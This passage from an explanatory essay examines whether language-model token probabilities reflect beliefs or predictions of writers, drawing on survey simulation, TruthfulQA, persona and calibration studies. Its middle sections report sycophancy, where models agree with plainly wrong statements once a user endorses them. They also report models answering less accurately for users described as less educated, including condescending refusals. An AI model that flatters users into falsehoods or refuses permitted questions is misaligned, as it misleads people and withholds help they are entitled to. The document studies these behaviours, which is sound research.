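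What a population believes can also differ from what is true. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that answers the question "Is Earth flat or round?" with "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%, figures taken from a 2022 survey of American adults. Such a model could be excellent at predicting what that population would say, but a 10% degree of belief that Earth is flat would be absurd for anyone with access to the scientific evidence.

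They add that drawing answers at random hides the disagreement it is meant to represent. Each user sees only one view, and about one in ten gets a confident statement that the Earth is flat. They would prefer a model that always answers that most people believe the Earth is round, that scientific evidence supports this, and that a minority disagrees.

The share of people who give an answer can also understate how likely the answer is to be true. If 25 people answer a question independently and each has a 69% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Wagner and Abend note that this "wisdom of the crowd" applies in some domains and not in others. Relying on it would be risky in the Canberra example, because people who say "Sydney" tend to do so for the same reason, so their mistakes are not independent.

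Text is also a skewed source because the people who write most are not a representative sample of the population. A pollster can correct for this by choosing and weighting respondents, but ordinary training on text does not. So even if the model predicted its training text perfectly, the 0.69 could differ from the share of Australians, or of adults anywhere, who would name Canberra.

### Using the probabilities as survey results

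Some researchers adopt the writer-prediction reading openly. To simulate a survey, they describe a group of people in the prompt, ask a question with lettered options, and treat the probabilities of the letters as the shares of the group who would choose each option. If the question asks for an opinion, there is no correct answer for the writer to know, and the fact drops out of the formula:

P(answer | text) = Σ P(writer | text) × P(writer gives that answer)

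The flat Earth objection does not apply here, because the researcher wants to know what people think, whether or not they are right. The remaining question is whether the shares are accurate.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) began with a test in which the prompt stated a coin's chance of heads and asked for a simulated toss, so the models had all the information they needed. Their token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated chance. The models came much closer when they wrote out a sequence of 30 tosses or stated the chance directly.

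The results were similar for surveys of political views, cultural values and interest in books. Meister and colleagues measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move between options to match the survey. For GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the average error was 0.55 with token probabilities and 0.23 with stated percentages. The token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same probability, which produced an error of 0.36.

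GPT-4 is a post-trained model, so its token probabilities may reflect which answer it should give more than how a population would answer. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) also tested base models, using 20 collections of human answers. For factual questions, the target was still the share of people who chose each option, whether or not it was correct. On their scale, 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving every option an equal share. The best base model scored 15.9 with token probabilities, and the best model overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 with stated percentages. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the models differ too. Base models did better than their own post-trained versions on the questions where people disagreed most.

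*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison of eight methods, using 32 million simulated answers from ten post-trained models. The paper advises against token probabilities, although their disadvantage depended on the survey. For the 2025 German election, with ten options, stated percentages reduced the error by about 0.30 compared with first-token probabilities. For the 2016 US presidential election, with three options, the difference was not statistically significant. The token-probability methods also tended to give less consistent answers when the researchers reversed the options or labelled them with letters.

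Much of the error comes from probabilities that are too concentrated on one option, which a simple correction can partly fix. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average. By this measure, giving every option an equal share is worth 4.4 respondents, while the raw token probabilities of three small models were worth only 1.3, 1.8 and 3.9. They then fitted two constants on other surveys, one to flatten the probabilities and one to adjust options such as "don't know", which raised all three models to between 6 and 7 respondents. One model's corrected token probabilities were slightly more accurate than the percentages it stated. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), corrected token probabilities gave the closest match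 in 10 of 24 settings.

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 85 base models and found that those trained with more computing power more accurately predicted answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of opinions. The researchers expect slower progress for populations that English web text represents poorly, which would make sense if token probabilities predict what a writer would say.

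The strongest current models can replace only a small poll. In tests by Bang and colleagues, the percentages Claude Fable 5.2 stated were as accurate as a poll of 23 people on older surveys and 49 people on surveys from after its training. If opinion is split 60 to 40, a sample of 23 people typically misses by about 10 percentage points. Different models also make similar mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points, the next best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. The researchers suggest that the models draw on much the same public record and so lack the same information.

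A good average can also hide large errors on particular questions. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option (not necessarily the raw token probability). They told it to predict a randomly drawn respondent's answer rather than choose the most correct or socially desirable one. On six questions about US adults, its errors ranged from 1.9 to 23.5 percentage points. Its errors were even larger for some subgroups. Among men who described themselves as having traditional values, 56% said that men and women have similar abilities at work, but the model predicted 16%. It apparently exaggerated how closely the two attitudes are related.

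These failures show that 0.69 is not a reliable estimate of the share of people who would name Canberra. Survey respondents also differ from people who write web pages, so a base model could predict its training text well and still get a survey wrong. The failures don't support reading the probability as a degree of belief, since a probability can predict people's answers poorly without being a belief about anything.

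### Completing a sentence and answering a question about it

If the probability describes a writer, it should change when the prompt gives the writer a different task. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of finding out what a model predicts. The direct way is to give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and read the probabilities of "is" and "are". The other is to quote the same words and ask which word is most likely to come next. They write that a model that does the second task perfectly "should have identical probability distributions over the next word" in both cases.

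Hu and Levy tested six models on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two last words, judging whether a sentence is good English, and choosing the better of two sentences. The direct method nearly always did best. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. They conclude that a model's poor answers to questions about language do not prove that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

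Wagner and Abend reject the premise that the probabilities should match when a model completes the sentence and when it is asked for the likeliest next word. When it completes the sentence, its probabilities should match the frequencies of the possible next words. The question has one right answer, so if "are" is the most common continuation, its probability should be close to 1. They therefore argue that the gap in performance comes from an inherent difference between the two tasks, not a defect in the models.

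They are right about the premise. If "are" follows 60% of the time, a model that answers the question correctly will say "are" every time, so its probabilities will differ from those for the direct completion. This can also explain a low score on the first of the four tasks, where Hu and Levy scored each model by the log probability it gave to the actual last word. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the most common word scores very low whenever the writer chose another.

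The explanation does not work for the other three tasks, where the score depended only on whether the better option got the higher probability. After "The archer released the", a model should prefer "arrow" to "interview" whether it is completing the sentence or answering a question about it, and concentrating probability on the best answer cannot reverse that preference. Lower accuracy on these tasks means the models answered some questions badly even though their direct probabilities favoured the right option. Hu and Levy's main conclusion therefore still holds despite the objection, at least for the models they tested, which are several years old and much weaker than current ones.

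The probability a model gives "Canberra" depends heavily on the exact prompt. After "The capital of Australia is", a model with a credence of 0.98 that Canberra is the capital may give "Canberra" only 0.69 because it predicts that some writers will name the wrong city. If the prompt is a question about what the capital is and implies a writer who wants to be right, the same model should give "Canberra" a probability close to 1. If the prompt is a question about which word is most likely to follow "The capital of Australia is", the right answer depends on what people write. If most writers named Sydney, the right answer would be "Sydney", even for a model that was certain the capital is Canberra.

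## Tests that separate doubt about the fact from differences between writers

A model that is nearly certain of Australia's capital and a model that is unsure of it can both give "Canberra" a probability of 0.69. One way to tell them apart is to change the implied writer while keeping the question the same. Another is to show each model one writer's answer and measure how much its prediction of the next writer's answer changes.

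### Changing the implied writer

A researcher can put "The capital of Australia is" into an encyclopaedia entry and into a careless forum post, then compare the probabilities the model gives to "Canberra". The two probabilities should be the same if they are degrees of belief about Australia, but if they are predictions of what the writer will put, they should differ when the two kinds of writer make different mistakes.

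Suppose that encyclopaedia editors always name Australia's true capital, while 40% of forum users write "Sydney" whatever the capital is. By the formula for combining the writer and the fact, a model with a credence of 0.98 in Canberra gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 in the encyclopaedia and 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.59 in the forum post. For a model with a credence of 0.69, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.60 × 0.69 = 0.41. The probability is 40% lower in the forum post for both models, because the percentage drop depends only on what they expect of forum users. Each model's own doubt about the capital is reflected in its encyclopaedia probability.

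This works only if the better-informed writer knows the answer. If the writer has to guess, the probability can be close to 1 even when the model is in doubt.

Earlier answers in a text can also be evidence of how careful its writer is. Suppose half of writers are careful and answer wrongly 5% of the time, and half are careless and answer wrongly 40% of the time. A model with a credence of 0.98 that Canberra is Australia's capital would initially give "Canberra" a probability of 0.76 as the writer's answer. If the text already contains three wrong answers about chemistry, the writer is almost certainly careless, and the probability falls to 0.59. Three right answers raise it only to 0.86, since careless writers also get most questions right. Chemistry answers are not evidence about Australia's capital, so the model's credence should stay at 0.98 in both cases.

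### TruthfulQA and imitated falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known collection of questions for such tests. It has 817 questions on health, law, superstition and other topics that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The paper calls a false answer that is likely in the training text an "imitative falsehood".

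The best model tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models usually did worse. True answers fell from 37% for the smallest version of GPT-3 to 20% for the largest. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version's answer was seven years of bad luck. The smallest version's answer was only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative.

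Lin and colleagues had discarded some questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which lowered its score. But the GPT-Neo/J models, which they had not used to choose questions, showed a similar decline, from 44% to 27%. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception, and larger models did better on these versions. For example, GPT-3 wrongly placed the origin of fortune cookies in China but correctly placed that of chocolate chip cookies in the United States.

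This pattern is what the writer-prediction reading predicts, because a model that is better at predicting text should also be better at reproducing popular mistakes. It does not rule out the credence reading, since a larger model could have picked up the superstitions as beliefs. Changing the writer is a more direct test. Lin and colleagues did this with the largest GPT-3 by putting different text before the same questions:

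| Implied writer | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Professor Smith", told to avoid common myths | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| Person in an online chat | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| Blogger | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Someone answering trivia questions | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% |

The professor's lead is mostly due to caution. The prompt tells the professor to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and TruthfulQA counts that reply as true. On answers that are both true and informative, the professor does no better than the blogger.

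The trivia and conspiracy prompts make a fairer comparison, because about 98% of the answers were informative with both. The conspiracy prompt contains three worked examples whose answers are conspiracy theories or quack remedies. True answers fell from 20.4% with the trivia prompt to 12.5% with the conspiracy prompt. The real difference is probably larger, because Lin and colleagues had used the trivia prompt to discard questions. On the 380 questions they did not filter, the average truth score was 0.28 with the trivia prompt and 0.16 with the conspiracy prompt.

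These experiments recorded only the model's top answer, so they could not detect a change in probability that left the top answer the same. To apply the test to a number such as 0.69, a researcher would have to group answers by meaning and compare their probabilities. The scores also don't indicate how truthful current models are. By 2022, the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had already begun to improve with size on a multiple-choice version of the test.

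### Describing the person who asks

A less direct test changes the description of the user instead of the writer. A writer may adapt an answer to the reader even though the facts don't depend on who is asking. Perez and colleagues (2022) put a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before TruthfulQA questions and found that models endorsed more misconceptions for the uneducated user. They also found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts.

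Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that Perez and colleagues did not report how the models performed without a biography. They added this comparison and tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B. On TruthfulQA, all three were significantly less accurate when the biography described a less educated user than when there was no biography. On 1,000 science exam questions, the effect was weaker, and for GPT-4 it was not statistically significant.

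Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals. Claude refused to answer less educated users who were not native English speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when given no biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the question seemed outside the user's experience and that it did not want to mislead them by guessing. A refusal lowers measured accuracy even if the relative probabilities of the possible answers stay the same, so researchers should report refusals separately.

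Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, found no such effect in six models on 750 reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell by about 1% whether the biography described an educated or an uneducated user, and the difference between the two was only 0.1%.

The results are compatible if the user's description matters mainly when a question has a popular wrong answer. A writer might plausibly repeat a misconception about mirrors to a superstitious reader, but few arithmetic problems have a wrong answer that one group of people prefers. The writer-prediction reading would explain this pattern. The evidence for it is weak, though, because the two studies used different biographies and mostly different models. Both studies also tested post-trained models, so the effect could come from human raters who rewarded answers that confirmed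 their existing beliefs, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest.

### When the writer is evidence about the fact

A change in a token probability shows that the probability is not a pure credence only if the model had no reason to change its credence. Suppose users are right nine times out of ten when choosing between Sydney and Canberra, and a user says that Australia's capital is Sydney. A model with a credence of 0.98 in Canberra has odds of 49 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the user's statement divides those odds by 9, which lowers the credence to 0.84. A starting credence of 0.69 should fall to 0.20. A large shift can therefore be a reasonable response to evidence.

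The shift should be tiny for facts the model hardly doubts. The same statement lowers a starting credence of 0.9999 only to 0.999. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports an experiment with plainly wrong statements. When the prompt gave no user opinion, all but the smallest model rejected these statements nearly 100% of the time. When the prompt added that the user agreed with the statement, the models tended to switch and agree too. A user's opinion is hardly any evidence that a plainly wrong statement is true, so a change in credence is a poor explanation for the switch.

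More recent work has used larger versions of these designs. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects, and separately how often it replaces a wrong answer with a correct one. Comparing the two rates would help here, since a model that treated objections as evidence should change its answer more often when it was unsure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes a test that labels each user claim as valid or invalid, so that agreeing with a valid claim does not count against the model.

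*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) changes the writer more directly, by assigning each of 13 models 275 characters and comparing them with the ordinary assistant. Its 4,950 prompts ask for agreement with opinions on politics, ethics and personal choices. These prompts suit a study of flattery, but they include no fixed fact against which to measure a shift. The same characters would better test the two readings if they answered questions about capitals, dates or chemical symbols.

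A clean test uses questions with a settled answer and a popular mistake, and varies only features of the writer that carry no information about that answer. If the question is what Australia's capital is, the test can describe a forum user as careless, but not as having grown up in Canberra, because that would make the user's answer more reliable. The test should also reword each text without changing the writer, since paraphrasing alone can change the probabilities.

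### Truthful and untruthful personas

If a model's answers depend on the writer, the model must pick up on some signs of who is reliable. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that reliable sources share features, such as a formal style, and that models learn to treat them as a group, which they call a truthful persona. On this hypothesis, a model infers from the text whether the writer belongs to the group and answers accordingly.

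They looked for signs of this in Alpaca, a small post-trained model. A simple classifier read Alpaca's internal state after the question but before the answer, and predicted whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable.

Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. This raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The training and test questions had no facts in common, so the training could not have taught Alpaca the test answers. Training on ordinary trivia did not help, which suggests the improvement did not come from general practice at answering questions.

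Alpaca may instead have learned the shortcut of answering "no", which is often correct because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. This drop is better evidence than the gain that training can change the kind of writer a model imitates across many subjects.

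To test where the personas come from, Joshi and colleagues trained a small network on arithmetic written by imaginary agents. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. When some agents were reliable on every operator and others on none, the network extended each agent's habits to an operator it had never seen that agent use. When the agents were reliable on different operators, the network showed no clear pattern. A model therefore needs some consistency among reliable writers to tell them apart from other writers.

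### Asking for two answers

The other test leaves the kind of writer alone and uses two answers to the same question. Take the model with a credence of 0.98 in Canberra that expects 30% of writers to put "Sydney" regardless. If two writers answer independently, the probability that both put "Canberra" is

0.98 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.98 × 0.49 = 0.48

Now take the model with a credence of 0.69 that expects every writer to name the true capital. If one writer puts "Canberra", so will the other, and the probability that both do is 0.69. The two models give the same probability to one answer and very different probabilities to a pair:

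| Prediction | Writers differ | The model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| First writer puts "Canberra" | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Both writers put "Canberra" | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Second puts "Canberra" after the first does | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Second puts "Canberra" after the first puts "Sydney" | 0.66 | 0.00 |

To tell the two models apart, the text must include the first answer when the model predicts the second. It must also make clear that the second answer comes from a different writer, because someone who has answered "Sydney" once will probably do so again. Running the same prompt twice does not work, because the random draws are independent and both models answer "Canberra" twice about 48% of the time.

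The method measures doubt about what writers will say, which can differ from doubt about the fact. Suppose a model is certain that Canberra is the capital but treats it as equally likely that all writers know this and that only 38% do. It then gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.69. After one writer puts "Canberra", the probability for the next writer rises to 0.83, although the model had no doubt about the capital to begin with. Showing the model more answers would reduce its doubt about how many writers know the capital. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) makes the general point that doubt about a source of answers disappears with enough of its answers, while random variation in the answers remains.

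The test has a more serious problem when the model shares a mistake with some writers. A model that is certain the capital is Sydney, but expects 69% of writers to put "Canberra", gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.69 both before and after seeing another writer put it. Its predictions are almost the same as those of the model with a credence of 0.98. The test can show that the model is not in doubt, but the researcher needs other evidence to find out which answer the model treats as true.

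### Training a model to predict pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict the first answer, then the second after seeing the first. They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's work. A student who knows the subject gains nothing from peeking, so they use the improvement from seeing the first answer to measure what the model doesn't know.

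Let p(y) be the probability of answer y, and p(y | y) its probability after another writer has given the same answer. Johnson and colleagues define a confidence score:

C = p(y) / p(y | y)

For "Canberra", the score C is 0.686 / 0.70 = 0.98 if writers differ and 0.69 / 1 = 0.69 if the model is unsure. In both cases, C equals the model's credence that Canberra is the capital. This holds whenever writers name Canberra only if it is the capital. If a is the share of writers who name the true capital and c is the credence, then p(y) = ac and p(y | y) = a, so their ratio is c.

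The score fails as a credence when writers share a mistake. The model that is certain of Sydney but expects 69% of writers to put "Canberra" has p(y) = p(y | y) = 0.69, so C is 1 for an answer the model is certain is wrong. Johnson and colleagues prove that, for a model with accurate probabilities for pairs, 1 − C limits the chance that an answer is one the writers would never give. A popular misconception passes this test because some writers do give it, and Johnson and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

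Ordinary training cannot separate doubt about the fact from differences between writers. Suppose a model predicts heads with a probability of 0.5. It may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell apart two coins biased in opposite directions. One toss per coin gives the same results in both cases, but two tosses of the same coin agree more often if it is biased. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves a related result, that a model trained on only one answer per question can estimate its total uncertainty but cannot tell how much comes from each source.

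Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The models had to predict the share of people who would choose each label and the likely error in that prediction. The best model trained on pairs predicted an average squared error of 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. A group of eight ordinary networks, whose disagreement is a common measure of uncertainty, predicted 0.014 when the actual error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the pair-trained model predicted 0.153 and the actual error was 0.150. The eight networks still predicted 0.014, although their error had risen to 0.148.

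In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of pi, such as "That's an even number". The statements varied in both wording and content. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, that sentence had a raw probability of about 0.025 because the model could have written so many other things. Its confidence score was 0.53, close to the one-in-two chance that an unknown digit is even. The score for "Sure, that's six" was less accurate, at 0.25, when an unknown digit has about a one-in-ten chance of being six.

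Across thousands of digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit of 1 − C. Filtering by the score let the model give more answers with fewer errors than filtering by raw probability or by grouping answers with the same meaning. A few scores exceeded 1, which should be impossible, and some malformed answers scored around 10,000. Pairs of long texts are hard to predict accurately, so a score far above 1 indicates that the method has failed for that answer.

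The main obstacle is that few questions come with two independent answers. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the method from pairs to larger groups of answers and suggests collecting them from crowds of human labellers or from another model. Larger groups give more detail, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten possible answers make 100 pairs and 1,000 groups of three. Whoever collects the answers also chooses which writers C is about, such as geographers or forum users.

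### Repeating an answer in the prompt

A researcher who cannot retrain a model can put an answer in the prompt and see whether the model copies it. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, use the Swedish lake Vänern as an example. A model may be uncertain how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it lacks the fact, and how to continue "Vänern is" because many continuations are reasonable. The researchers expected a model to copy a suggested continuation more readily when it lacked the fact.

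Ahdritz and colleagues first take several likely next tokens from the model. For each one, they build a new prompt with the original text, that token, a marker for the start of a new document and the original text again. If the model now concentrates its probability on a few tokens, they take its original uncertainty to be a lack of knowledge. To check the results, they used a much larger model. If the larger model was confident at the same point in the text, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as a lack of knowledge.

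The copying method did better than chance. Simple classifiers trained on the small model's internal state distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty more than 90% of the time when given one example of each. This suggests that models contain information about the source of their uncertainty that the next-token probabilities do not show separately. The check is imperfect because the larger model also has gaps in its knowledge, which the method counts as normal variation in the text.

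*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) sets out the steps of a similar method from *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, by Yadkori and colleagues (2024). The researcher asks a question, adds the model's answer to the prompt and asks for another. After grouping answers with the same meaning, the researcher calculates how much the first answer tells us about the second, using a quantity called mutual information:

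I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of answers a and b. If the answers are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b) and I is 0. In the Canberra example, I is about 0.001 bits if writers differ and 0.89 bits if the model is unsure. A high value therefore suggests missing knowledge, because disagreement between writers alone gives a value near zero. The 2025 paper applies this measure to computer programs with only three samples per task, so its estimates for any one task are rough.

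But copying can have other causes. Text often repeats itself, and successive statements in a document usually come from the same person. A model that has learned this will copy "Sydney" even if it has no doubt about the capital. A marker for a new document reduces the problem but may not remove it. A post-trained model may instead avoid the first answer, because a request for another answer can imply that the first was wrong.

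A good control is to repeat the test on questions that have several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) provides 539 sets of matched questions, including "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". A model that knows both factions should not become certain of one after seeing it in the prompt. If it does, then its copying of answers from the prompt on other questions is poor evidence of doubt.

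The same study shows why such tests are necessary. It used 16 common measures of uncertainty to pick out wrong answers from five models, including GPT-4.1. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the probability of the answer scored 0.58 on questions with one right answer and 0.42 on questions with several. The models' stated confidence fell further, from 0.61 to 0.26. All the measures did worse on questions with several right answers because they counted variety among correct answers as a lack of knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that a separate signal for ambiguous questions improves error prediction, though its method needs examples that people have labelled as ambiguous.

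### What a shift proves

If the probability of "Canberra" changes with the writer, and who the writer is gives no evidence about the capital, then the raw probability is not a pure credence. This holds even for a small change, as long as it is larger than the changes caused by harmless rewording. The results from TruthfulQA and from plainly wrong statements are hard to explain if raw probabilities are pure credences, at least for the models tested.

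The model may still have a credence of its own, since someone certain that Canberra is Australia's capital would still expect careless writers to put "Sydney" sometimes. Just before their arithmetic network answered, Joshi and colleagues could read the true answer from its internal state at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whether or not the agent it was predicting was reliable. The answer to an unrelated sum was much harder to read. The network had apparently computed both answers and then output the one that matched the agent.

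This shows that a model can contain the right answer while writing the wrong one, but not that it believes the right one. The network could have stored the two answers only as what two different groups of agents write, without marking either as true. Someone who wants to attribute a credence to the model would still have to show that it treats the two answers differently when no agent is involved.

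A probability that stays the same is harder to interpret, because the writers may all give the same answer, the prompt may have failed to change the implied writer, or post-training may have taught the model to answer as a single assistant whoever the text implies is writing. Using both tests narrows the possibilities. If a probability of 0.69 rises to 0.98 in an encyclopaedia and hardly changes after another writer's answer, the best explanation is that the model expects writers to differ. If it stays at 0.69 in the encyclopaedia and rises close to 1 after one independent answer, the model probably lacks the fact.

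## Measuring calibration, and what a good result shows

A single question cannot show whether a probability of 0.69 is accurate. Canberra is the capital of Australia whether a model assigns that answer a probability of 0.3, 0.69 or 0.95. Calibration is a property of many answers, so measuring it requires a large set of questions with known answers.

### How to calculate calibration error

A researcher records the model's most probable answer to each question, along with its probability, and marks the answer right or wrong. For open questions, the probability is usually the semantic confidence. The next step is to sort the answers into groups with similar probabilities and compare each group's average probability with the share of its answers that are right. In a perfectly calibrated model, the two are equal at every level of probability. Here is an invented result for 1,000 questions:

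| Answers | Average probability | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average probability|

For this table, the calibration error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.062. The average probability over all 1,000 answers is 0.60 and the share answered correctly is 0.558, a difference of 0.042. The calibration error is larger because the model is underconfident in the lowest group and overconfident in the others, and taking absolute values stops these errors from cancelling.

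Some of the error is due to chance. The share of correct answers in a group of 300 has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so the gap of 0.10 is probably real, but the gap of 0.04 may not be. Since every gap counts as positive, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 0.02 on this test.

How answers are grouped also affects the measured error. Suppose half the answers in a group have a probability of 0.62 and are right 72% of the time, while the other half have a probability of 0.78 and are right 68% of the time. The group's average probability and its share of correct answers are both 0.70, so the table shows no error. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten groups that each cover an equal range of probability, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten groups with equal numbers of answers.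 Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version of the measure. Small differences between the errors in different papers therefore mean little.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Good calibration does not require any information about individual questions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day. The forecaster is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

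The AUROC measures separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score depends on both calibration and separation. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

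Compare two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly:

| Measure | Model that gives every answer 0.70 | Model that gives right answers 0.99 and wrong ones 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The second model is badly calibrated, but discarding every answer with a probability below 0.9 removes all its mistakes. A fitted correction could also repair its probabilities. No correction can help with the first model, because its probabilities contain no information about which answers are wrong.

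Calibration therefore matters to the credence reading only when a model's probabilities vary between questions and are higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones, because such a model must be using some information about each question.

### Multiple-choice and true/false questions

Kadavath and colleagues ran the best-known early study, using Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and a lettered list of options. The researchers then recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter. Most of the questions came from BIG Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks.

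The largest models were well calibrated in this format. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It was also good on some tests that were hard for the models. Across the BIG Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable relationship between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was worse in BIG-Bench's usual format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out the whole answer. Lettered options keep different wordings of an answer from competing for probability, because each letter is a single token. Kadavath and colleagues wrote that they would not expect calibrated probabilities if the model could not see the options before choosing.

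They also paired each question with one proposed answer, either the correct one or a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The 52-billion-parameter model was again well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. This format is the basis for P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when judging its own answer.

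When Kadavath and colleagues replaced only the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. The largest model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples did not help.

A model that finds Washington far more plausible than Obama can choose between them by comparison, without judging whether Washington is right. To choose "none of the above", it has to judge every other option. But the same model did well on the true/false questions, which also require judging a single answer, so a general inability to judge is not the whole explanation. The true/false task may have been easier because its wrong answers were chosen at random. The model may also have learned from exam papers that "none of the above" is seldom the right choice. In that case, its probabilities reflected the habits of people who write exams, which would fit the writer-prediction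 reading. Kadavath and colleagues did not test the exam-paper explanation.

### Open questions

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether calibration extends to questions without a list of options. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: one of school maths problems, one of mostly competition-level maths problems, TriviaQA (trivia questions), and SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen to be difficult for OpenAI's earlier models).

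For each question, they gave the model five worked examples, sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and measured semantic confidence. They marked the question right if the most common meaning matched the answer key. With 50 samples, a semantic confidence of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.065, so each question's estimate is rough. They used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset, which makes the averages much more precise.

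Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or in a full sentence. Reward training and step-by-step reasoning often made calibration worse. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated. In the multiple-choice results, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated, perhaps partly because reading a lettered list and replying with the right kind of token is a separate skill.

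Calibration does not differ by model size, even though accuracy does. A small model gets most SimpleQA questions wrong, so its answers must vary a great deal from one sample to the next for it to be calibrated. A larger model gets more questions right, so it must give the same answer more often. In both cases, the spread of the model's answers matches its rate of success.

Other ways of calculating confidence give less encouraging results. Tan and colleagues took answers written by post-trained models and averaged the probabilities that the matching base models gave to their tokens. For one Llama model's answers, the calibration error was 0.03 on TriviaQA, but 0.25 and 0.30 on two other collections of factual questions, Natural Questions and SQuAD. This is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' results, because an average over tokens is not the probability of an answer. If a name has two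 tokens with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.98, the average is 0.54, but the probability of the whole name is about 0.10. The results show that the claim "base models are calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies how confidence was calculated and on which questions.

### Why training on text produces calibration

Training never scores a base model on whether its probabilities match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the good results by arguing that if a model were badly calibrated, there would be an easy way to lower its log loss.

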